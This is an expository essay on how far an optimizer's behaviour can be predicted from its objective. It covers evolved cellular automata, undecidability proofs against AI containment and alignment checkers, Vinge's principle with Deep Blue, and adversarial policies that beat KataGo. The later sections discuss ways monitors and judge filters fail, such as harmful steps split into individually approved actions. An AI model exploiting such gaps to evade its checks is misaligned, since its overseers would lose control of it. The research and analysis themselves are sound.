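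Among the 956 three-state machines, Wolfram found no strong link between a machine's payoff and the complexity of its behavior, which he again measured by compressed size. The top scorers included both simple and complicated players. He also tested cellular automata, playing 19,683 three-color rules against 16 two-color rules. There, the highest scorers tended to behave more simply, and the rules with the most complicated behavior had average payoffs near zero. So even the direction of any link between winning and complexity depends on the kind of program playing.

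Wolfram also had the machines play the prisoner's dilemma. The best two-state machine was grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent first defects and then defects forever. Tit for tat finished well down the ranking, although it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's famous tournament among programs that other people submitted. The two results are consistent because the opponents were different. Wolfram's field includes every possible two-state machine, such as one that defects once and then always cooperates. Grim trigger keeps exploiting that machine, while tit for tat returns to cooperating with it.

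The best strategy also depends on the length of the game. Grim trigger takes the lead only after 13 rounds, and the top three-state machines reach their final order only after more than 500. The goal of getting the highest average payoff therefore does not determine a strategy unless we also know the opponents and the number of rounds.

Wolfram concludes that there is basically no way to find out who will win except to run the contests. This is easy for the smallest machines. Two machines with two states each have only four combinations of states, so their moves must start repeating within four rounds. Two three-state machines must start repeating within nine. The winner is much harder to determine in some matches between cellular automata, and in one it was still unclear after 500 rounds.

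An observer who sees only a few matches can also miss much of a larger machine's behavior. Wolfram evolved a ten-state machine that eventually wins every round of matching pennies against each of the 22 two-state machines. It wins by settling into different groups of its ten states against different opponents, so watching it beat some of them would not reveal how it plays against the rest.

### Evolving rules to find the majority

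Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das gave their automata the density classification task, which has a right answer for every starting row. The cells form a ring, and each holds a 0 or a 1. If most cells start as 1s, every cell should become 1, and if most start as 0s, every cell should become 0. The automaton has about twice as many steps as there are cells. An ordinary computer can count the 1s, but each cell in these experiments updates using only its own value and those of the three neighbors on either side. The rule table therefore has $2^7 = 128$ entries, which gives $2^{128}$ possible rules, as many as in Wolfram's four-color family.

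The obvious rule, which gives each cell the majority value among the seven cells in its neighborhood, fails because solid blocks of 1s and 0s soon form and neither kind can displace the other.

Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996) searched for a better rule in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*. They started with 100 random rules and tested each one on 100 random starting rows of 149 cells. A rule's score was the fraction of rows it classified correctly, so the score did not specify how the rule should classify them. They kept the 20 best rules unchanged and made the other 80 rules for the next generation by splicing pairs of those 20 and adding a few random mutations. They repeated this process for 100 generations.

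*The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, 1998) reports the results of 300 runs. In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer for almost every row, which is right about half the time. In 280 runs, the best rules used what the paper calls block expansion. If the starting row contains a block of about eight or more 0s, one such rule expands that block until it fills the ring. Otherwise, it turns every cell to 1. Long blocks of 0s are more common when 0s are in the majority, so this worked for about 90% of the rows used in the search.

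The rules from the remaining nine runs compare the sizes of regions. They first turn each neighborhood into solid 1s or 0s, much as the majority vote does. In the best example, a boundary with 1s on the left and 0s on the right stays still. At a boundary with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, a checkerboard of alternating 1s and 0s appears and spreads in both directions at one cell per step. The checkerboard crosses the smaller region first and eliminates it. The larger region then advances into the checkerboard at three cells per step, overtakes its far edge and fills the ring. The researchers call these moving boundaries particles because they carry information across the ring and interact when they meet.

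Crutchfield and colleagues then tested the rules on 10,000 rows in which every cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1. These rows are the hardest to classify because they have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

| Rule | Correct, 149 cells | Correct, 599 cells | Correct, 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among seven cells | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly always ends in all 0s | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
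| Expands blocks of 0s | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Best particle rule | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

Block expansion works poorly on larger rings because long blocks are more likely to appear there by chance. A block of at least eight 0s occurs in about 25% of random rows of 149 cells and about 86% of random rows of 999 cells, so on the larger ring such a block is weak evidence of which value is in the majority.

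All the runs had the same objective and search procedure, yet they produced strategies that behave very differently outside the conditions of the search. More than nine runs in ten produced rules that look for long blocks, although an observer who knew only the objective would have expected rules that find the majority. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this partly to the fixed ring size and to starting rows that became too easy once the rules had improved. An observer would have needed to know about these features of the search, as well as the objective, to predict the outcome.

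### Why no rule can always find the majority

Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state cellular automaton of this kind classifies every row correctly on rings of every size. In *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees* (2011), Bušić, Fatès and colleagues give a short proof by contradiction. They show that a perfect rule could never change the number of 1s in a sufficiently long row, but it would have to change that number to turn mixed rows into solid ones.

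To see why, suppose that a rule with three neighbors on each side turns some ring of 100 cells with 60 1s into one with 61. Joining 100 copies of that ring's row end to end and adding 2,001 0s gives a ring of 12,001 cells with 6,000 1s, so 0s are in the majority by one cell. After one step, nearly every copy has gained a 1. Only the few cells next to the added 0s can turn out differently, so the ring now has at least 6,092 1s, which is a majority. A perfect rule must take the 12,001-cell ring to all 0s from its starting state but to all 1s from its state one step later, and it cannot do both. The same method works if the rule removes 1s, or if the row starts with a majority of 0s.

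Bušić and colleagues extend the result to rules that involve chance and to grids with more dimensions. From the proof, we can predict without running anything that every rule a search finds will misclassify some row on a ring of some size, but we can't predict which row or how often the rule will fail. By 1998, the best known rule of the type Crutchfield and colleagues studied was right about 85% of the time on the hard test with 149 cells.

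The task becomes possible with small changes to the system. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* (Fukś, 1997) showed that two elementary rules solve it perfectly if one runs for a set time and the other then takes over. No probabilistic rule is perfect, but *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016) notes that researchers have found a family of them that makes the probability of error as small as desired. *Non-trivial automata networks do exist that solve the global majority problem* (Balbi, Perrot and colleagues, 2026) identified networks in which the local majority vote succeeds when the cells have different connections. Whether a system can meet this objective thus depends heavily on how its parts are connected and what they can do.

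### Learning to control an automaton

*Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) places agents on a two-dimensional automaton whose rule stays fixed, whereas the search in the experiments so far changed the rule. An agent sees a block of nine cells, counts the live ones and can change only the center cell. Its goal is to bring the density of live cells to a chosen level. It learns by flipping the center cell and checking whether the count at the next step is closer to the target. If it is, the agent becomes more likely to make the same change when it sees the original count again.

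When the cells stay as the agents leave them, the agents learn the obvious policy of turning the center cell on if the count is too low and off if it is too high. The density ends up close to the target. In this case, we can predict both the agents' actions and the result well from the goal.

The objective is a much worse guide to the result when the automaton has dynamics of its own. In one version, a cell with no live neighbors switches its value at every step, and without agents the density never settles below 38%. Agents with a target density of zero learned to turn cells off wherever they could learn anything, but 20 of them on a grid of 10,000 cells lowered the density only to about 30%.

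The Game of Life was harder still. It normally settles at a density of no more than about 3%, so Bagnoli and colleagues tried targets between 1% and 3%. A single agent always drove the population to extinction, because small disturbances easily destroy the patterns that survive in Life. Several agents kept some cells alive while learning together, but applying the policy they had learned led to extinction. This was partly because changing the center of an empty block never brought the next count closer to the target, so the agents never learned what to do there. When the researchers set the impossible target of nine live cells out of nine, the agents learned to turn on every cell they visited, but the density rose to only about 6%.

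## The proof that no program can certify every machine harmless

The researchers who put agents on the Game of Life learned what the agents would do by running them. Nobody would want to test a dangerous machine by running it, so it would be better to have a program that examines the machine's code and input and reports in advance whether it will do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no such program can be right about every machine.

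Suppose that someone has a perfect checker, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it answers "yes" if program R does harm when run on input D and "no" if it does not. The proof does not need a definition of harm. It needs only one procedure, HarmHumans, that finishes in a finite time and certainly counts as harmful. It then goes as follows:

1. Take any Turing machine T and any input I.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T halts, runs HarmHumans.
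3. T is only a calculation with no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker, without running it. The answer reveals whether T halts on I.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible, where containment means a control program that lets R run if it is harmless and blocks it otherwise. Preventing harm is easy if the control program may also block harmless machines, since it could block everything, or everything that nobody has proved harmless. The theorem rules out only a control program that never blocks a harmless machine and never lets a harmful one run. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able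 to control superintelligent machines*, is a much stronger claim. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that programmers cope with other undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers, and that the error rate could be arbitrarily small, though never zero.

### Rice's theorem

The same argument works for many properties besides harm, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes (which output, if any, it gives for each input), not how its code is written. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

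To prove it, let P be such a property, and let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input. Suppose first that LOOP lacks P. Some program has P, so choose one and call it S. For any Turing machine T and input I, build a program B that does the following with its own input x:

1. It runs T on I and ignores the result.
2. If T halts, it runs S on x and returns the output.

If T halts on I, B gives the same outputs as S, so it has P. If T runs forever, B never gives an output, just like LOOP, so it lacks P. An algorithm that could always tell whether B has P would solve the halting problem. If LOOP has P instead, choose an S that lacks it, and the same construction works with the answers reversed.

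Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the word "semantic" when they state the theorem, but the theorem is false without it, because some properties of a program's code are easy to check. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the example of having a particular number of states, which can be checked by counting them.

Rice's theorem also covers whether a program pursues a given objective, if we define "pursues" by what the program does. On the 11 by 11 grid, for example, the agent must reach the top-right corner in as few moves as possible. We can say that a program pursues this objective if it produces a shortest path from every starting cell. Some programs do this and others don't, so no algorithm can decide the question for every program. The hard cases include programs that run T on I before guiding the agent along a shortest path, because the agent never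 moves if T never halts.

The objective is very simple and a shortest path is easy to recognize, so the difficulty comes from allowing any program. If the policy is a table with one move for each cell, an observer only has to check 120 entries. The question is also easy if the program is deterministic and must choose each move within 1,000 steps of computation. The observer can run it from every starting cell and stop at the first wrong or late move. The shortest paths from all the cells add up to 1,210 moves, so this takes at most 1.21 million steps.

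Someone might instead mean that a program pursues an objective only if it represents the objective internally and searches for actions that score well. A program that plans its path could then pursue an objective, while one that looks up the same moves in a table could not. Since programs with identical outputs could differ in this property, it would not be semantic, and Rice's theorem would not apply to it.

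### The long-run behavior of cellular automata

Cellular automata have a similar theorem. It concerns questions about a rule's limit set, which contains every row that can appear arbitrarily late in a run. These questions vary the rule, whereas the undecidable questions about Rule 110 kept the rule fixed and varied the starting row.

Rule 128 is a simple example. At every step, each stretch of 1s loses a cell from each end. The limit set includes a row with ten 1s in the middle of endless 0s, because a block of 1s that is $10 + 2t$ cells long shrinks to ten cells after $t$ steps, however large $t$ is. It does not include a row with ten 0s in the middle of endless 1s, because a stretch of 0s gains two cells per step, so after five steps every such stretch is at least 11 cells long.

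Jarkko Kari proved in 1994 that every property of limit sets is undecidable if some automata have it and others lack it. In *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata*, Guillon and Richard (2010) showed that this is still true of one-dimensional automata whose cells have only two possible states, with one exception. An algorithm known since 1972 can decide whether the limit set contains every possible row. Their theorem allows neighborhoods of any size. With neighborhoods of three cells there are only 256 rules, so a finite list could hold all the answers.

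Limit sets can include rows that almost never appear in practice. For example, Rule 128 produces a block of ten 1s at a late step only from a carefully chosen starting row, while typical rows fill up with 0s. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (Delacourt, 2021) proves that the undecidability remains even if we ignore such atypical cases. For any Turing machine, Delacourt builds an automaton in which special cells divide the starting row into segments. Each segment simulates the machine until it halts or runs out of space or time. If the machine halts, some segment is long enough for the simulation to reach that point, and it then releases a state that spreads across the whole row, much like Grim's strategy bomb. If the machine never halts, the simulations erase themselves and leave a second automaton running undisturbed. Deciding which of these two outcomes is typical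 would therefore solve the halting problem.

### What the theorem leaves open

By Rice's theorem, for every semantic property that some programs have and others lack, and for every checker, there is some program about which the checker gives a wrong answer or no answer. Because the quantifiers come in this order, the program can depend on the checker. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such a program. Like the program $q$ in the halting proof, it contains the checker and does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

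A different checker may handle that program correctly. The owner of the original checker could add the program to a list of exceptions, but the corrected checker would then fail on another one. Every checker must fail on infinitely many programs, because if it failed on only finitely many, adding them all to the list would make it perfect. These programs might still be very rare. The theorem does not imply that most programs are impossible to check, or that any particular one is.

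Rice's theorem is about whether one algorithm can answer a question for all programs, with no limit on their running time. People sometimes confuse it with computational irreducibility, which is about how much work a prediction takes, and wrongly conclude from it that we can only find out what most programs will do by running them. What a program prints in its first million steps is decidable, even if the only way to find out is to run all million steps. Compilers also find many shortcuts without running the program, and some can replace a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ with the formula $n(n+1)/2$.

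A forum post, *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, applies the theorem to agents that can read each other's source code. It argues that one agent could not reliably work out how another makes decisions, and so could not tell whether blackmail would succeed. One reply points out that a program consisting only of "return 0" obviously halts. Another cites programming languages such as Coq, whose type checker accepts a program only if it can establish that the program will halt. These languages avoid the halting problem by also rejecting some programs that would halt. Similarly, someone who wanted other agents to understand a program could write it in a form that is easy to check.

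*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes a similar objection to the containment argument. It compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers likewise need to know only about the particular program they are working on, and they have already proved that an entire operating system works correctly.

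CSER adds that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. But hard cases, such as the twin-prime program, can arise without any intent to defeat a checker. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, which it considers a major source of risk.

### Whether capable machines must be able to run any program

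Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes HarmHumans. If the machine will run any program that its input describes, including HaltHarm, then no algorithm can decide which inputs will lead it to do harm. This is true even for a single machine, as it was for Rule 110.

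The ability to run any program makes a machine's harmfulness undecidable only if the programs it simulates can trigger the harm. The cellular automaton Rule 110 can run any program, but the rightmost 1 of a finite pattern in an empty row never changes. A computer with no network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, but it cannot send an email. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subprograms, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people generally choose their calculations for a reason.

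Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that autonomy itself implies undecidability. Azadi calls an agent autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- It has internal states that do not depend only on its current input.
- Its actions come partly from its own internal logic.
- It can read from its environment and write to it.

The proof matches an agent's states to those of a universal Turing machine and uses the environment as the tape. This shows that *some* agents that meet the three conditions can carry out any computation, but Azadi concludes that all of them can. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows a stored schedule and detects dirt meets all three, but in a closed room, with a small fixed memory, it cannot simulate every Turing machine.

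Azadi's theorem also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals. One such goal is to simulate a universal Turing machine, so the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which real systems do not have.

### Time limits

Fox argues that Rice's theorem does not apply to many of the traits people want in AI systems, because those traits are not semantic, meaning that they depend on more than a program's outputs. An autonomous bus heading for a cliff, for example, may have less than a second to choose a path. Adding pointless loops to its program would not change its choice but would delay it until too late. Containment can also depend on more than outputs. A program might write a secret to its memory and erase it before giving a harmless output, but someone watching the memory could still learn the secret.

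Fox acknowledges that a trait can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. For example, no algorithm can decide whether a program both halts on every input and has an even number of states. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any program halts on every input, since adding an unused state to a program with an odd number makes the number even without changing what the program does. Fox also proves that a trait is undecidable if it differs from a semantic one by only finitely many programs.

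Fox's objection works best against Alfonseca and colleagues' further claim that no algorithm can recognize a superintelligent machine. That claim rests on Rice's theorem, which doesn't cover properties that depend on a program's speed, as intelligence plausibly does. The main proof about harm uses HaltHarm directly instead of Rice's theorem, so it still holds if harm means any harm at any time.

A time limit does not always make a question decidable either. Consider a program that receives an input of length $n$ and runs T on I for $n$ steps. If T has halted by then, the program does harm; otherwise it stops. This program always finishes quickly, but it is harmless on every input if and only if T never halts on I. So no algorithm can decide, for every program that always finishes quickly, whether it is harmless on all inputs. To make this decidable, we also have to limit the length of the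 input.

### Building machines from parts already proved aligned

Melo and colleagues consider systems with both limits. An ordinary feedforward neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, an observer could run it on all $2^L$ inputs and check every output. But an input of only 1,000 bits would require about $10^{301}$ runs.

They therefore recommend guaranteeing alignment from the start. Designers would begin with a few models and operations they have proved aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This produces an infinite family of systems that need no further checking. The halting problem does not prevent this, because the designers never have to judge an arbitrary program.

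One such design adds a filter to a model that always halts. A second program, the judge, checks the model's input and proposed output. If the judge rejects the output, the system instead returns a standard output that the judge is known to accept. Everything the system returns is therefore certain to pass the judge's check, even if nobody understands the model. Melo and colleagues recognize that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. The system may also be less useful if it often has to return the standard output.

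Two programs that always halt will also halt if we run one after the other, but a program that repeats one of them in a loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps calling a language model until it produces a certain output. They suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. The agent then always halts, but approving each output separately may still not prevent harm. For instance, a judge that allows any bank transfer below $1,000 would also allow a hundred transfers of $900.

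### Finite computers

Undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. Like Grim's game on a finite grid, a computer with $M$ bits of memory and no further input must eventually stop or start repeating itself. This happens within $2^M$ steps, so running it for that long settles whether it halts. In practice this is infeasible even for tiny memories, because 300 bits (less than 40 bytes) have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states.

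Whether a question about arbitrary programs is decidable depends on which quantities have a fixed limit:

| What the observer asks | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program do harm within $t$ steps on one input? | Yes | The observer can simulate $t$ steps |
| Does it ever do harm on one input, with $M$ bits of memory? | Yes | It halts or repeats within $2^M$ steps |
| Does it do harm within $t$ steps on any input of $L$ bits? | Yes | There are $2^L$ inputs to try |
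| Does it ever do harm on one input, with unlimited memory? | No | HaltHarm |
| Does it do harm on any computer of finite size? | No | HaltHarm does harm on some finite computer if and only if T halts |

Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not Turing-complete, so they cannot carry out every computation. Rice's theorem therefore does not make questions about them undecidable. However, checking a neural network of a common type is NP-hard. A method that could always do it in polynomial time would also give us fast methods for a large class of problems that researchers believe have none.

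Agarwal concludes that a checker can have any two of three properties, soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. A sound checker never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a tractable one always finishes in polynomial time. For example, a checker that certifies everything is complete and tractable but not sound. The conclusion that no checker can have all three follows from the hardness result alone, if we accept the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution.

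Agarwal's second argument is meant to apply however powerful the checker is. A tractable checker can try only a limited number of inputs, and a misaligned system might differ from an aligned one only on inputs that the checker did not try. But this assumes that the checker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only for inputs between those values, so a checker that tries no input there cannot tell them apart. A checker that can read the code, however, can compare $\theta$ with 0.05. Even one that sees only outputs can distinguish these two systems by trying the input 0.05.

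Agarwal also trained a small network to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. A fast, sound checker certified parts covering up to 49% of the square. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the parts the checker could not certify may have contained real violations.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite hardware does not avoid undecidability. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm decides, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a grid, with time along one side and the tape along the other. For each machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt. Some finite grid fits this description if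 and only if the machine halts.

If the finite structures represent possible hardware, no algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe on every finite computer. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, so it is also decidable for all computers up to a given size, since there are finitely many of them. The theorem matters only if the size has no limit. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a guarantee must cover every size because an AI that modifies itself might move to any configuration. However, its owners could restrict its hardware.

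The paper's stronger conclusion about self-modification does not follow. The paper claims that an algorithm can certify a system's continuing safety only if the system's behavior eventually stops changing. Suppose the only unsafe behaviors are outputting 7 and failing to give an output, and each modification replaces every output with its distance from 10. A program that always outputs 3 is safe now but will output 7 after its next modification. A program that always outputs 1 will switch to 9, then back to 1, and so on. Its behavior never stops changing, but we can easily prove that it will always be safe. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly predict the effect of the next modification for *every* program, but we can still prove what will happen to this one.

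Gumbau Mezquita also argues that finite questions can be intractable, giving the example of chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions. No computer could examine them all, but some predictions do not require it. For example, a bishop moves only diagonally, so it stays on squares of one color in every possible game.

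## Chess and Go engines: predicting the result but not the moves

The rules of chess guarantee that a bishop stays on squares of one color, but to predict who will win, we need to know how well the players play. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its programmers were much weaker players than Deep Blue or Kasparov, so they could not have worked out its moves in advance. They still had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone.

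Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the chess computer Deep Blue to argue that people can predict the result of a game without predicting the moves. If one of Deep Blue's programmers could always predict its next move, that programmer could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. None of them could play that well, so none of them could predict all its moves. They could still expect it to win because they knew that it searched for moves that led to winning positions and that the search worked well.

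The *Vinge's Principle* entry on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped create, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he could not write a story about a character far more intelligent than himself. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a capable agent's moves but confident of their result.

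The principle does not apply to tic-tac-toe, where anyone can learn perfect play. It also allows many correct predictions in chess. A beginner can often tell that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken, but can't predict its moves reliably enough to play at its level.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer gives every legal move a probability, and RandomBlue picks its own moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but he should expect Deep Blue to win far more often. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake, while one from Deep Blue is probably better than any the observer had found. His confidence in Deep Blue comes from knowing how it chooses its moves, which the probabilities for single moves do not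 capture.

One reader of the Arbital entry objects that a person could do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is true in principle, but the entry restricts its claim to people without a machine. Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Someone with another Deep Blue could predict the first one's moves, but could also play just as well by copying them.

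The principle also affects agents that design other agents, because the designer must approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The designer can still prove general statements, such as "every move the successor makes is legal", without listing the moves.

### Predicting a score from ratings

Chess ratings put a number on an observer's confidence. In the system that Arpad Elo devised, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

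$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A gap of 800 points gives $E = 1/(1 + 10^{-2}) \approx 0.99$. The stronger player should therefore score about 99 points in 100 games, and the observer can predict this without knowing a single move.

The formula can also predict the result between players who have never met. Every difference of 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. If Ann is rated 400 points above Bob, and Bob 400 above Carol, then Ann should score ten points for each of Bob's, and Bob ten for each of Carol's, so Ann should score 100 for each of Carol's. The prediction assumes that a player's strength is a single quantity that carries over from one opponent to another.

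Ratings are a much less reliable guide to the result when the players are close in strength. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½, which corresponds to a rating gap of less than 60 points, and had lost their previous match 4 to 2. Its programmers could be confident that it would beat an ordinary club player, but not that it would beat Kasparov.

### How hard it is to find the best move

An observer who assumes a player is perfect still has to work out what perfect play is. This can be very hard even when the objective is as simple as "checkmate the opponent's king".

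Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete. Generalized chess uses an $n$ by $n$ board, with more pieces on larger boards, and the problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as $2^n$ or $2^{n^2}$ steps. As with Rule 110 and the class P, we can efficiently translate every other problem in EXPTIME into generalized chess. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so generalized chess has none either. Unlike the limit on shortcuts for Rule 110, this result does not depend on an unproved assumption.

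The theorem describes how the computation needed for perfect play grows with the size of the board, so it does not establish how hard perfect play is on the ordinary 8 by 8 board. It also leaves out the rules that end long games in a draw.

In some games, no algorithm can always determine the winner, however long it runs. Alex Churchill, Stella Biderman and Austin Herrick showed this for a trading card game in *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (2019). They arranged the cards so that the game imitates a Turing machine, and the first player wins if and only if the machine halts. Every move by both players is forced, so an observer can predict each next move with certainty but may have no way to predict the result, which is the opposite of the situation with Deep Blue.

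Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved a similar result in 1999 for agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. In these problems, the world has a finite number of states. The agent's actions change the state with known probabilities, but the agent gets only partial information about the current state. An algorithm could try every plan if the agent were limited to, say, 50 steps, but when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every such problem whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold.

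Near-perfect behavior can be much easier to compute than perfect behavior. Suppose each step's reward is at most 1 and counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The steps after the first 100 can then add at most $10 \times 0.9^{100}$, or about 0.0003, to the total, so a planner that ignores them loses almost nothing.

Practical programs for games such as chess and Go therefore have to approximate the best move, and they will sometimes choose a worse one. We cannot tell from their objective where they will make these mistakes.

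### An opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) looked for such mistakes in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

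Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when the scoring rules for computer play put the adversary ahead. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

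The researchers repeated the training against this protected version and got an adversary that used a different method. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games.

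The adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, but it is a poor Go player, and even amateurs beat it. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs would have to be higher still, but KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs.

The result is consistent with Vinge's principle. The adversary could predict KataGo's moves because it had access to KataGo's network, and anyone with that access can also play strong Go by copying the moves. The training instead used the predictions to find positions that KataGo misjudges.

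People can use the method without a computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

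### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. For the first, they repeated a two-step process for nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training a new adversary against the updated KataGo. For the second, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its original network, which combines information from small neighborhoods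 of the board, might have trouble judging large groups.

New adversaries defeated all three defenses. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, also reports a result for the December 2023 version with more search.

| Program | Defense | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
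| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More of the same training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table capture a ring of stones, but the rings differ in size, shape and the stones they enclose. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a program trained on some of them may still fail against others. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which the December 2023 version of KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

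The defenses did make attacks harder. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, since a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

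### Average results and worst cases

Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's record in ordinary games was an accurate guide to how it would do in other ordinary games, but almost no guide to how it would do against an opponent searching for its mistakes.

An average weights each situation by how often it comes up. Suppose a program has a weakness that appears in one ordinary game in 100,000. Even if it loses every one of those games, its win rate falls by only 0.001 percentage points. But an opponent who can bring about that situation in every game will always win. Anyone who claims confidence in the program's results therefore has to say which opponents it will face.

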